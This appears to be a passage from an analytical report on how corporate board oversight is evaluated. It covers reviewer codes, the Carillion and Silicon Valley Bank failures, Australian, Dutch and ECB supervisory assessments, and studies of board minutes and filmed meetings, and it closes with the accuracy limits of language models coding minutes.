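The study led to a voluntary code for reviewers. Under the original plan, firms would sign the code, and a public register would list the signatories by the end of 2021. The government would review the results three years after the register opened and could then consider making the measures mandatory. The register's operator would check that firms had made the required disclosures but would not judge their work.

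The second edition, the Chartered Governance Institute's *Code of Practice for board reviewers* (2023), has no signatories or register. Any reviewer can apply it and should commit to all four of its principles, which cover competence, independence, dealings with clients and what clients publish. Reviewers are only "encouraged" to explain on their websites how they apply the principles. Without a list of signatories, the government's three-year review no longer has a starting point. An independent working group did review the code before the second edition, but this was a much smaller exercise than studying whether the market had improved. The Institute has since set up its own accreditation scheme and a directory of approved reviewers. It tells charities and other non-profit organisations that accredited firms "have undergone full scrutiny".

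According to the Chartered Governance Institute's 2023 code, some clients have restricted a reviewer's access to particular directors or asked reviewers to alter their findings. The Institute advises a reviewer in this position to raise the matter with a contact at the company, normally an independent director, and to be willing to withdraw as a last resort. If a company is about to publish a misleading account of the review, the reviewer should object in writing and send a copy to the regulator. A reviewer should not normally stay with one client for more than six years, or about two full reviews.

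The 2021 draft allowed reviewers to break confidentiality only if they discovered unlawful practices or if a regulator or court demanded information. They may now also do so when they believe it appropriate to raise concerns with a relevant authority. This could matter if a board were neglecting a serious danger, but reviewers have no duty to raise concerns, and one who did so could expect to lose clients.

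There are no minimum qualifications for reviewers. The code suggests experience of boards, knowledge of governance and behaviour, a business or financial background, and tact. It does not list knowledge of the client's industry and its hazards. A reviewer with these skills could tell an AI company whether its directors felt free to question the head of safety, but would probably need technical help to judge whether the head of safety was giving the directors an accurate picture.

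### Carillion

Carillion was a construction and services company that built hospitals, maintained prisons and held hundreds of other public contracts. It went into liquidation in January 2018 with almost £7 billion of liabilities and £29 million in cash. It had been a FTSE 350 company for years, so the Code's provisions on annual evaluations and external reviews applied to its board.

In July 2017, a little over four months after publishing its annual report for 2016, Carillion announced that it was writing down the value of its contracts by £845 million. Two House of Commons committees jointly investigated the company's later collapse and published their report, *Carillion*, in May 2018. They found that the non-executive directors had failed to scrutinise or challenge reckless executives, and could not give convincing evidence that they had made any difference. The committees described the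 chairman, Philip Green, as an unquestioning optimist.

A review like Cranswick's would have had a fair chance of detecting some of this. A reviewer can observe whether anyone disagrees with the chief executive in a board meeting, and can ask directors for an example of a decision they changed. But the chair commissions the review, hears the first conclusions and is responsible for acting on them, which is a serious weakness when the chair is part of the problem. Interviews are also a poor way to detect a lack of challenge, because directors who wrongly believe they are challenging management will say that they are.

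The contracts would have been much harder for a reviewer to assess. In 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority concluded that three Carillion executives had known that the UK construction business was deteriorating and had not told the board or its audit committee. The board papers would therefore have lacked the most important information. The finding partly supports the non-executives, though it does not excuse their failure to ask harder questions about a company with so much debt and such thin margins. To learn about the deterioration, a reviewer would have had to talk to people working on the contracts, which the Code does not call for.

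When a company collapses soon after a reviewer praised its board, this proves that a favourable review does not guarantee that the company will survive. The reviewer's notes, if available, may also show which step of the review went wrong. But a single collapse is almost no evidence of how often reviews go wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of boards will see their company collapse in the next three years, and that reviewers praise 95% of the other boards. If reviewers also praise 90% of the boards heading for a collapse, a favourable review should lower an investor's estimate of the risk only from 1% to about 0.95%, which makes it nearly useless. If they praise only 30% of those boards, a favourable review lowers the estimate to about 0.3%, which is very useful. In both cases some companies will collapse after a favourable review, so news reports of such collapses don't show whether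 reviews are useful.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare reviewers' private verdicts on many boards, including those of companies that did not fail, with what later happened to the companies. The FTSE 350 should produce about 117 reviews a year. At the assumed failure rate, only one or two of the companies reviewed each year would collapse within three years, so gathering a dozen failures would take about ten years of reviews. Researchers would also need the full reports, which companies do not publish.

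## Commonwealth Bank of Australia and supervisors' assessments of bank boards

A reviewer hired by a board sees only what the company agrees to show, whereas bank supervisors can demand documents and question executives. They can also raise the amount of capital a bank must hold, which costs its shareholders money. Most supervisory assessments of boards are confidential, but Australia published an unusually detailed one in 2018.

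In August 2017 Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, sued the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, for repeatedly breaching laws against money laundering. Within weeks the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, announced an inquiry into the bank's governance, culture and accountability. In earlier scandals, the bank had charged for financial advice that customers never received, and its insurance arm had used an outdated definition of a heart attack.

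APRA appointed a panel of three: John Laker, a former chair of APRA; Jillian Broadbent, an experienced company director; and Graeme Samuel, a former head of the competition regulator. *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) describes their work, which took a little over six months. With a team from APRA and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, they interviewed more than 90 people, including the chairs of the main board committees. They read over 10,000 documents, including board papers, minutes and internal audit reports. About 6,000 staff answered a survey, and around 110 managers took part in focus groups. The bank provided the documents voluntarily, but it had good reason to cooperate because APRA sets its capital requirement.

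The panel concentrated on the previous five years and on non-financial risks, such as failed systems, broken laws and mistreated customers. Laker had run APRA, the bank's supervisor, until 2014, so the period began during his tenure. The terms of reference covered the bank's failings but not APRA's.

### Three red reports

The bank's internal auditors gave its money-laundering controls a red rating, their worst, in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In 2015 they attributed the lack of progress since 2013 to nobody being responsible for fixing the problem, and in 2016 they found that significant issues from both earlier reports were still open.

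The board's audit committee did not routinely receive these reports. Its members read a summary by the internal auditors, and hardly anyone except the chair asked for more. The managers responsible for the failings did not have to explain them to the committee in person. The committee described its approach as a "light hand on the tiller". The chair was diligent and met the auditors before every meeting, but his expertise may have made things worse, since the other members relied on him to tell them what mattered.

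The risk committee knew even less. When the audit committee discussed the second red report in August 2015, it did not formally refer the matter to the risk committee. The full board later asked for an update, but the risk committee's reports did not reflect how serious the problem was until November 2016. The chairs of the two committees sat on each other's committees to prevent such gaps, and anyone assessing the board's structure would have counted this overlap as a strength. Yet members who sat only on the risk committee could not remember receiving the red reports.

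Problems stayed open for a long time throughout the bank. Over the three years to June 2017, the time taken to resolve the most serious issues rose from 200 to 275 days. In October 2017 Laker and colleagues looked at serious audit issues still open from reports with unsatisfactory ratings. The bank had extended the deadline at least twice for more than a quarter of them, and 39% of these had been open for over two years. The oldest issue APRA had raised, on data quality, was due to close in December 2019, after more than six years.

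Staff sometimes closed issues without fully fixing them. An internal audit report from December 2014 covered five weaknesses in the bank's anti-money-laundering controls, and staff had closed four of them without fully dealing with the risk. A director who asked only how many issues the bank had closed would have been wrongly reassured.

The panel found examples of "good news" messaging, though it did not find that executives routinely misled the board. In one case, the audit committee received an account of an external review that included essentially only the favourable parts. In another, executives told the risk committee about gaps in the bank's controls, then cited a single example to reassure it that the process was largely working. In a third, interviews suggested that managers had filtered what they told a subsidiary's board to keep their own options open.

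The board papers omitted some bad news. Directors saw customer satisfaction scores, on which the bank had ranked first among the major Australian banks since July 2015, but no figures or analysis on complaints. A bank can have an excellent average score and still treat many customers very badly. Committee reports came last on the board's agenda, and earlier items often used up the time meant for them.

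### How profits hid the weakness

Laker and colleagues concluded that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank. Australia's economy had grown without interruption for 27 years, and the bank had done better than its rivals. Its people took this as proof that it was well run and cautious. One interviewee said that staff assumed the controls were satisfactory because losses had been low. That inference is reasonable for controls against daily events such as card fraud, where a bad control soon costs the bank money, but not for a control that is needed once in ten years.

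The directors had assessed themselves every year, as APRA's rules required. They repeatedly found that the audit committee worked well, and directors and executives told the panel that it was "slick" and "world class". Yet a comparison with other large banks would have shown that parts of the committee's work were below normal standards. The self-assessments did correctly indicate that directors were not challenging executives enough. But the panel dated the real improvement to the arrival of a new chair in 2017, so knowing about the weakness had apparently not been enough to fix it.

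In December 2015 APRA told the bank that its risk system was not effectively identifying, escalating and addressing significant operational risks. The bank admitted several specific faults but rejected the general conclusion. The board began to receive regular reports on old issues, but the third red report on money laundering still came nine months later.

The panel knew about the scandals before it started, so hindsight may have biased its findings. Its judgements about the board's "tone" are more likely to be affected than its findings from the audit reports, because the bank's own auditors had rated the controls red in 2013, four years before the lawsuit.

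APRA added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success 'Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). The bank also signed a legally enforceable undertaking to carry out a plan covering all 35 of the panel's recommendations. An independent reviewer approved by APRA would report on progress every three months (Commonwealth Bank, 2018). The bank finished the plan in 2021, when the reviewer delivered its thirteenth report. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the bank now had to show that the changes would last (Commonwealth Bank, 2021). He was right to treat that as a separate matter, since completing a list of actions is only weak evidence that they worked.

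### Thirty-six boards mark themselves

APRA then asked the boards of 36 other banks, insurers and pension funds to assess themselves against the inquiry's findings. It gave them no template because it wanted to see how seriously each board would take the job. All had replied by mid-December 2018, and APRA's *Self-assessments of governance, accountability and culture* (2019) reported on the results.

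Some boards copied the inquiry's methods, using case studies, interviews and staff surveys, and many hired consultants to challenge their conclusions. A few treated the self-assessment as a formality and argued that the Commonwealth Bank's problems could not arise in a business of their size or type. Guerdon Associates' *APRA's findings on boards' self-assessment of governance, accountability and culture* (2019) put the number of such boards at six to eight.

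In their assessments, almost all the institutions admitted to some of the same weaknesses. They had neglected non-financial risks, were unclear about who was responsible for what, and had trouble describing their own culture. One had divided responsibility for a problem among several leaders, all of whom had left by the time it looked at the issue again some years later. Boards and executives already knew about most of the problems, and some had tolerated them for years.

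Many of the self-assessments described a respected board that challenged management suitably, while also reporting weaknesses in most or all of the areas the inquiry had covered. The institutions also largely denied being complacent, insular or too collegial. APRA called these passages "notably less critical" than the rest and asked whether directors had a blind spot about their own effectiveness.

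A board's self-assessment can praise the board and admit to bad controls without contradicting itself, because a good board can inherit them. But most of these boards had known about the bad controls for some time, which makes the praise hard to accept. It is less clear whether a blind spot explains the praise. The directors were writing to APRA, which had just imposed a A$1 billion capital penalty on a competitor, and some may have seen their own faults and chosen not to report them. Petschler reports in *Boards have a blind spot when assessing their own effectiveness*, an article for Australia's institute of company directors, that APRA planned to test the question further.

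If dozens of institutions had similar weaknesses, the ones the original inquiry found at the Commonwealth Bank cannot fully explain why that bank in particular ended up in court. Such weaknesses may have made trouble likely at all of these institutions, and which one was caught first may have been a matter of luck. In July 2019 APRA raised the capital requirements of three other big banks, ANZ, National Australia Bank and Westpac, by A$500 million each. Four months later AUSTRAC sued Westpac over more than 23 million alleged breaches of the money-laundering laws. APRA had been right to worry about Westpac, but its equal increases did not distinguish Westpac from the other two banks.

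### Reading the board packs

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which enforces directors' legal duties, took a more direct approach, using its legal powers to obtain more than 29,000 documents from seven large financial companies, including the Commonwealth Bank. It also held 60 voluntary interviews with directors and executives. ASIC's *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* (2019) focused on what happened in the boards' risk committees.

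The papers for one risk committee meeting averaged 293 pages across the companies, and just over 700 at the company with the longest. One chair had recently received 900 pages for a round of board and committee meetings and thought that 130 would have covered the issues. Important warnings appeared in appendices or after good news. One chief risk officer's report mostly described the risks rated green before turning to those over the limit.

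Each board had approved a risk appetite statement, which set out how much risk the company would accept and usually how to measure it. At one company, 62% of the measures for non-financial risk were over the limit or approaching it, compared with 6% of those for financial risk. One non-financial risk stayed over its limit for 30 months. ASIC concluded that boards were tacitly accepting risks they had formally ruled out.

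ASIC then looked in the minutes for signs of active oversight, such as a director asking a question, requesting more analysis or rejecting a proposal. It found them in 29% of the items that needed a decision and 32% of the others. At one full board meeting, management asked for approval of three matters after the fact because it had failed to ask in time, and the directors "expressed concern" but approved all three.

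The 29% figure needs careful interpretation because the minutes were brief and formulaic and may have left out lively arguments. Of the six companies whose risk committees met without management, only two fully minuted those sessions. ASIC also found more signs of active oversight on non-financial risk than on financial risk, although the rest of its evidence suggested the opposite. One of its explanations was that companies had begun to record discussions of non-financial risk more deliberately. A board that knows regulators are counting questions can easily record more of them. In Canada, where the regulator expects minutes to show that directors challenge management, record-keeping has become more rigorous. ASIC thought this would probably encourage real challenge too, which seems plausible but is much harder to check.

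ASIC sent each company private feedback and published its findings without linking them to individual companies. Shareholders therefore learned a good deal about Australian boards in general but could not tell which findings applied to the companies they had invested in.

### Psychologists in the boardroom

Minutes are a poor guide to how people treat each other. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), decided to look at behaviour directly. According to VoxEU, it hired organisational psychologists and change management specialists, and from 2010 sent them to examine banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices.

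An examination usually starts because other supervisors have noticed something worrying. DNB's psychologists agree the arrangements with the institution, study its documents, survey staff, ask for self-assessments and interview board members, according to slides by Scholten (2015), a member of the team. FINSIA, an Australian association for finance professionals, reports that the research and interviews take about two months and that the examiners then sit in on a board meeting. DNB then writes a confidential report, discusses what should change and later checks whether it has.

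The examiners use the image of an iceberg. Above the water is what they can observe directly: how the group makes decisions, how its leaders behave and how people communicate. Below it are the group's dynamics, such as rivalries or fear of the chief executive, and the beliefs that members share. If a board approves every proposal without dissent, the observer first notes who speaks and who stays silent, then uses interviews to find out whether the silent members agree, feel intimidated or think the decision was made beforehand. Interviews at the Commonwealth Bank revealed something that minutes would be unlikely to show, which was that some people suspected the real risk committee meeting had taken place between its chair and the chief risk officer before the committee met.

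By 2015 DNB had carried out about 50 examinations. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* reports serious problems in the culture of more than half of the boards examined, commonly a dominant chief executive whom colleagues did not challenge. DNB tended to pick institutions that already worried it, so this proportion cannot be assumed to hold for all Dutch boards. Most of the boards examined were management boards, made up of full-time executives. DNB less often examined the separate supervisory boards on which Dutch companies place their non-executive directors.

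DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) reports on follow-up examinations of 19 banks since 2015, nine of them foreign. Many had improved their decision-making, but the supervisory board's role was still a problem at about half the banks. Some supervisory boards received information too late to challenge a decision, while others became so involved in daily business that they were almost running the bank. Roughly half the banks had an optimistic view of their own risk culture, and these tended to leave even less room for criticism, which is close to what happened at the Commonwealth Bank.

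An independent consultancy evaluated DNB's method by speaking to board members at nine institutions, outside experts and others, and found that they thought highly of it. As with hired reviewers, satisfaction is weak evidence that the verdicts are correct. Directors may also behave better than usual when a supervisor is in the room, as they may with academic observers. The surveys and interviews reduce this problem but cannot remove it. DNB maintains that behaviour has "a certain predictive quality" for later financial performance, but outsiders cannot test this because the reports are confidential.

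### A yearly score from the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB), which has supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014, gives each one a governance score as part of an annual review. A joint team of ECB and national supervisors first gathers information from the bank's reports, meetings and inspections. It then checks formal matters, such as whether the bank has the required committees and an independent audit function, and judges how well these arrangements work in practice. The team need not examine every topic in depth every year.

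The team scores the bank from 1 (the best) to 4 in each of four areas: internal governance and risk management, business model, risks to capital, and risks to liquidity (its ability to pay out cash on demand). The four scores feed into an overall score, which helps determine how much extra capital the bank must hold. Banks learn their governance scores, but the public doesn't. Scores make banks easier to compare than written reports do, but they leave out a lot of detail. A bank with excellent committees and a timid board might get the same 3 as a bank with poor committees and an assertive board.

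The ECB has paid growing attention to culture and has included DNB's method in its supervision. In 2024 it consulted on a guide to governance and risk culture, which covers the example set by leaders, open communication and challenge, responsibility for risks, and incentives such as pay. Frank Elderson, who championed the Dutch examinations at DNB, is now a senior ECB supervisor. Allen & Overy's *Culture matters* reports his argument that culture is a prudential matter because the wrong culture can drive excessive risk-taking, with Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank as his examples. He cited both banks after they had failed, and what supervisors said about Silicon Valley Bank's board while the bank was still open is a harder test.

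### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion.

The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank and its parent company, rated the group's governance satisfactory from 2017 to 2021. The group roughly tripled in size in the last two of those years, and in 2021 it became large enough to move to a different team of examiners with stricter standards. In May 2022 the new team issued three urgent findings, on board oversight, risk management and internal audit. That August it rated governance and controls "Deficient-1", the second-lowest of four grades.

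In April 2023, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published the official review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. He concluded that the board and management had failed to manage the bank's risks. Directors had not received adequate information from management and had not held management accountable. Barr also found that Federal Reserve supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had not made sure that it fixed known problems quickly enough. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

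The final rating, issued about seven months before the collapse, was right, but the earlier ratings were wrong, or at least far too generous, during the years when the bank was building up risk. The final rating was also secret, so depositors and shareholders could not act on it, and the Federal Reserve was still preparing an enforcement measure when the bank failed. Like the Commonwealth Bank's audit committee, the supervisors had correct warnings but were slow to act on them.

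As with Carillion, one failure cannot show how often supervisors' assessments are right. Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther's *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998) compared American supervisors' overall ratings with a statistical model based on banks' published accounts. Once a rating was more than about six months old, the model was generally better at identifying banks that would fail. But the overall rating combines management with capital, earnings and other factors, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about governance scores. Testing those separately would require many years of confidential scores.

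Such a study would also have to count false alarms. If supervisors criticised half of all boards and 1% of banks failed, only 2% of the criticised banks would fail, even if they accounted for every failure. The criticism would still help supervisors decide where to look next, but it would not justify telling depositors to withdraw their money.

### What access can reveal

Defenders of supervision can reasonably argue that late or imperfect assessments are better than the alternatives. A hired reviewer who interviewed the Commonwealth Bank's directors would have heard that the audit committee was world class. To find out otherwise, the reviewer would have needed the red reports, which most of the committee's own members had never asked for. APRA's team could read the audit reports, follow the same problem from 2013 to 2016, and survey thousands of staff. In the survey, 95% of the most senior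 managers were confident that the bank would protect them if they reported misconduct through a confidential channel, compared with only 68% of middle managers.

Supervisors can also compare companies without asking them to publish embarrassing papers. ASIC had the risk papers of different boards, so it could see that one board's were five times as long as another's. A supervisor can impose financial costs on a company that keeps a weak board, while a reviewer can do little more than resign if a client ignores the advice.

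Access is useful only if supervisors know what to look for and act on what they find. Federal Reserve examiners saw weaknesses in how Silicon Valley Bank managed interest-rate risk during their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but issued no formal finding on it in any of them.

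## Research that watches boards at work, from Israeli minutes to filmed meetings

Bank supervisors can demand a board's papers but rarely publish what they find. Academic researchers publish their methods and results, but they need a company's permission to see its board at work, and few companies give it. Most research on boards therefore compares public facts, such as the share of independent directors, with later profits. A few researchers have read full minutes, sat in on meetings or filmed them. Their studies are small, but they show what directors do in an ordinary year, when no scandal has brought in investigators.

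### Eleven Israeli companies

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, analysed the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The minutes were much fuller than most because they were uncensored and recorded what each person said. The state had such stakes in 34 companies, in fields from ports to weapons, and the eleven were mostly among the larger ones. Each company supplied a year of minutes from between 2007 and 2009. In total, the minutes ran to 4,758 pages and covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

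Miriam Schwartz-Ziv coded the minutes by hand, following rules set out in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's 2011 working paper. She divided them into 2,459 items, of which 1,422 were decisions and 1,037 were updates that needed no decision. For each decision, she recorded whether the board followed the chief executive's proposal fully, partly or not at all, and whether the directors all voted the same way. For every item, she recorded whether the board asked for more information and whether it took an initiative. Revising the details of a lease counted as a minor initiative, while helping to define what the company should do counted as a major one.

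| What the board did | Average company | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Departed fully or partly from the chief executive's proposal (decisions) | 2.5% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Split its vote (decisions) | 3.3% | 0% | 18.8% |
| Had two or more options to choose from (decisions) | 1.0% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Asked for more information or an update (all items) | 8.0% | 1.0% | 21.1% |
| Took a minor initiative (all items) | 4.7% | 0% | 10.9% |
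| Took a major initiative (all items) | 3.4% | 0% | 7.7% |

In 63% of meetings, the board departed from the chief executive's proposal, asked for information or took an initiative at least once. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach therefore called the boards "active monitors". The label is a little generous, because the boards did one of these things on only 19% of items. Meetings had about six items on average, so even a fairly quiet board would do something in most of them.

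The findings on which subjects made directors more active are more encouraging. Directors asked for more information on 26% of audit items, compared with 5% of the general updates that opened most meetings. About two-thirds of all items counted as supervision, although more than a fifth of these were formalities such as approving the previous minutes.

Nobody knows how reliable the coding is. Schwartz-Ziv checked all of it at least twice, but the confidentiality terms allowed only her and her doctoral supervisors to see the minutes, and no second person coded them independently. Another reader would probably agree with her about votes but might well disagree about what made an initiative "major", a category she described as having a soft definition.

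### What the votes leave out

One of the major initiatives concerned company cars. The board spent part of two meetings on which employees should get a car and what type, compared the rules with those of other companies, and wrote a new policy. At another company, the chief executive had to replace a major strategic partner. He told the board about the negotiations, chose the new partner himself and announced his choice as an update. The board later approved the legal papers. The first board looks much more active under this coding scheme, though the second company's decision mattered far more.

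The votes also don't show disagreements that end before anyone votes. At two of the companies, directors wanted large cuts to the proposed budget. One board insisted and got a new budget. At the other, the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the original budget. Their vote was coded as agreement with management, although the minutes recorded the argument.

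A low rate of disagreement can even be a sign of a strong board. Suppose a chief executive has 100 ideas in a year and the board would reject 20 of them. The chief executive correctly guesses 18 of those and drops them, so the board sees 82 proposals and rejects two, or 2.4%. A passive board that sees all 100 and rejects two has a similar rate, 2%, even though it has stopped only two bad ideas and the first board has stopped 20.

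In one case, a chief executive was good at starting projects but poor at running the company, and its operating figures got so bad that he stopped reporting them to the board. After many months, the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job, and some of them told him so. He found another post, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. The board had done one of its most important jobs, largely outside its meetings. But it had also gone without figures it used to receive, and a coding scheme based on what the board discusses has no category for missing reports.

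These companies may also be unusual. Government ministers appointed the directors, and reappointment did not depend on their performance or the company's. Directors earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expected, plausibly, that directors with more money at stake would be more active, but well-paid directors also have more to lose by annoying their colleagues. The boards were similar in size to those of listed companies, and the low rate of open disagreement fits older interview studies of large American companies. The figures are a useful starting point, but a company elsewhere with a disagreement rate of 1% or 10% would not necessarily have a worse or better board.

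### Sitting in and asking

An observer in the room can see how the other directors react to an objection. The Canadian researchers Richard Leblanc and James Gillies sat in on meetings of mainly Canadian boards for their 2005 book *Inside the Boardroom*. *Evaluating board effectiveness* (Nordberg and Booth, 2017) reports their conclusion that a director's influence depended above all on persuasiveness. Colleagues saw unpersuasive directors as "lone wolves". If that is right, counting objections is a poor way to measure oversight, because a board may ignore a director who objects all the time.

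Interviews can reveal what happens between meetings. Andrew Pettigrew and Terry McNulty used them in the 1990s to study power on British boards. *The Influence of Board Chairs on Director Engagement* (Bezemer, Nicholson and Pugliese, 2018) places this work among studies which found that directors and managers steer decisions by using influencing tactics and gaps in each other's information. McNulty later studied FTSE 350 directors with John Roberts and Philip Stiles. According to *Making boards effective*, they argued that a board's effectiveness depends more on how directors behave, for example whether they question and challenge, than on who sits on it.

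But directors who wrongly believe that they challenge management will tell a researcher that they do, just as they would tell an outside reviewer. Researchers can check such claims by filming board meetings.

### Two boards on film

Pugliese, Nicholson and Bezemer (2014), in *An Observational Analysis of the Impact of Board Dynamics and Directors' Participation*, compared directors' ratings of their own meetings with film of those meetings, which is close to the test needed for self-evaluations. They filmed three meetings at each of two small Australian organisations, called Green and Red, in 2010 and 2011. Both were membership bodies with annual turnover of A$4–5 million, and both faced a change in government funding that threatened their survival. Green had seven non-executive directors and Red had eight.

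The researchers split the film into 48 agenda items, 24 for each board, and used software to mark when each person was speaking. From this they calculated how long each person spoke, how many turns each took, and what share of directors said nothing. The directors rated the discussion after each item and the whole meeting at the end.

Speaking time was about equally concentrated at both boards. On an average item, one person spoke for about half the time, and the top three speakers took about 85%. But 34% of Green's directors said nothing on an average item, compared with 15% of Red's. Green's chair took the most turns on 23 of the 24 items. At Red, the chief executive took the most turns on 16 items, and other people did on the rest. Red's directors rated their meetings 8.6 out of 10 on average, and Green's rated theirs 6.5.

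The directors' ratings matched the film on which board had more inclusive discussions. This suggests that self-evaluations contain some information, at least about whether everyone takes part.

This is weak evidence, though, because there were only two boards. The researchers reported the difference in ratings as statistically significant, but they based that calculation on 37 responses from directors. Any two boards will differ somewhat on both measures, and by chance alone the differences will point the same way half the time.

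Red also met for much longer than Green, 14 hours in total compared with six and a half. Pugliese and colleagues thought that time pressure explained much of the chair's interrupting at Green. It probably explains much of the silence too. On seven of Green's items, more than half the directors present said nothing, and six of those items lasted less than five minutes. One took 71 seconds, which was too short for nine people to speak.

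A larger problem is that both measures concern participation rather than oversight. People tend to like meetings in which they get to talk. The researchers did not code what the directors said, so a sharp question about the accounts and a friendly remark each counted as one turn. Red's chief executive was the main speaker on 17 of 24 items and may have been informing the board very well or charming it. Neither the film coding nor the ratings can distinguish the two.

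### Chairs and arguments

Bezemer and colleagues (2018) filmed meetings at three companies and interviewed the directors. They found that the more the chair was involved in a discussion, the less the other directors engaged with it. They suggested that chairs should support the discussion more and lead it less. This may be good advice, but the other directors' low engagement could also be what draws the chair in, since a chair will often step in when nobody is speaking.

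Veltrop, Bezemer and colleagues, in *Too Unsafe to Monitor?*, looked at what was said as well as who said it. They filmed seven meetings at five Australian financial institutions in 2013 and 2014, and picked out 16 occasions when directors disagreed with the chief executive for at least a minute. At three of the boards, the chair invited everyone's views and held back their own, and directors kept questioning the chief executive and tried to work out who was right. At the other two, the chair either dominated or offered little guidance, and directors argued with each other or withdrew. One of these boards spent nearly 30 minutes on disappointing financial results without settling anything.

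This is a better measure of oversight than counting speaking turns, because it tracks whether a challenge has any effect. It also shows that counting disagreements can mislead, since the two boards that argued most fiercely with their chief executives learned less from them.

The researchers then surveyed 310 outside directors on 64 Dutch boards. Directors rated the chair and how safe it felt to speak up, while each chief executive rated how much individual directors monitored management. The results supported the pattern in the films. Using separate raters kept directors from giving themselves good marks for everything. But a chief executive is a questionable judge of monitoring, and will not know when a director quietly checks management's account with the internal auditors.

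The survey also gives a rare estimate of how well directors' ratings distinguish one board from another. On the question of safety, only about 17% of the variation in directors' answers came from differences between boards. By the standard formula, the average of five directors' answers would have a reliability of (5 × 0.17)/(1 + 4 × 0.17), or about 0.5, where 1 is perfect. Directors on the same board mostly gave similar answers, but so did directors on different boards, which makes the boards hard to rank. A consultant who compares a client's average score with an industry benchmark has the same problem.

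### Which boards let researchers in

The five financial institutions had approached the researchers for reviews of their performance. Green, Red and the Dutch boards received feedback in return for taking part. A board that asks for criticism is probably more open than most, and a chair who bullies colleagues has good reason to keep cameras out, so the studies may understate how badly boards can behave. All the filmed boards described here in detail were also at membership organisations. The same three researchers worked on all of these film studies, so agreement among the studies counts for less than agreement between separate teams would.

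People may also behave differently when someone is watching. Members of Green and Red said that the cameras had not affected them, and one said, "It makes no difference". At the five institutions, one director thought the chief executive seemed quieter than usual, and no other director noticed a change. These answers are only partly reassuring, because people are poor judges of how an audience affects them. When one board asked for the cameras to stop during a sensitive legal discussion, the researchers stayed in the room and saw no change in how the directors behaved, although their own presence could also have had an effect.

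The cameras probably do little to change habits such as interrupting, which people find hard to suppress for hours. They could have more effect on whether a director raises an embarrassing safety problem at all, which would distort a study of catastrophic risk more seriously.

### One entry, two meetings

Most boards will never let in a camera, so minutes are usually the only record. They are also much shorter than the Israeli ones. Here is an invented entry of a common kind:

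> The Head of Safety presented the quarterly report. The Board discussed the overdue tests and asked management for an update at the next meeting.

In one version of this meeting, a director has read the appendix and noticed that the number of overdue tests has doubled. She asks who approved the delay. The answer is vague, so she keeps asking until the head of safety promises to finish the tests within a month. The board wants an update to confirm that they are done.

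In another version, the head of safety mentions the tests on her last slide and says her team is dealing with them. The meeting is 40 minutes behind schedule. One director says he is glad to hear it. The chair asks for an update at the next meeting, when another quarterly report is already due.

The entry is accurate in both cases. A coder using the Israeli scheme would record an update and a request for information for each board, and so count both as active. Regulators who look for signs of challenge in minutes, as Australia's have done, face the same difficulty.

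Minutes from several consecutive meetings are harder to misread than minutes from one. The board was probably serious about overdue tests if the next minutes give the number still overdue and a new deadline, and probably wasn't if the subject disappears. Minutes are also better evidence of neglect than of good oversight. It is a bad sign if a year of minutes never mentions a company's most dangerous activity, however well the directors discuss everything else.

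Even that sign becomes less reliable once companies write their minutes with outside readers in mind. Courts use minutes as evidence, so lawyers take care over what goes into them. Faegre Drinker's *Board Minutes Are Not a Job for AI* (2025) reports corporate lawyer Doug Raymond's argument that the company secretary should tailor minutes to the significance of each matter. This makes the minutes readable, but it also means someone inside the company decides what was significant. A secretary can mention safety in the minutes of every meeting without the directors spending any more time on it.

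### Coding by machine

Schwartz-Ziv had to read thousands of pages to cover eleven companies for one year. A language model could read minutes far faster and apply the same rules to hundreds of boards. Published studies that use language models to analyze board minutes and check the results against human coders are hard to find.

The nearest comparison is *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (2024), which tested models on transcripts of simulated negotiations that people had already coded. An early attempt matched the human codes only 30% of the time. Better instructions and examples raised the match rate to 73%, but it fell to 65% on transcripts from different simulations. The researchers estimated that the models' accuracy was higher, at 91% and 82% respectively. Models have improved greatly since and would probably do better now, but the drop on unfamiliar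 material is a reason to test them on real minutes before trusting them.

Other researchers have tested how well machines write minutes. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) reports that the organisers of the 2025 contest could not afford human graders for this task, so they used a language model to score the entries on qualities such as adequacy and relevance. However, a model that grades another model's work may overlook the same things the other model did.

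Even a very accurate model can overcount rare events. Suppose that a model classifies 95% of decisions correctly, both when the board departs from the chief executive's proposal and when it doesn't. The boards departed from the proposal in about 35 of the 1,422 Israeli decisions. The model would find about 33 of these, but it would also wrongly flag about 69 of the other 1,387. Two-thirds of the flagged decisions would be false positives, and the boards would look almost three times as independent as they were. A person could check the 102 flagged decisions in a day or two, so a model may be most useful for selecting decisions for people to read.

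Full transcripts would remove some of the ambiguity in minutes, and they are becoming easier to make. AI tools now draft minutes from recordings of board meetings, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Another law firm, Skadden (2026), warns that detailed records of confidential discussions could cause problems if a company has to hand them over in a lawsuit. Goodwin recommends a schedule for deleting recordings, transcripts and drafts, which stops automatically when the company has a legal duty to keep them. Many companies will therefore routinely delete recordings and transcripts that would be the best evidence yet of how their boards work.

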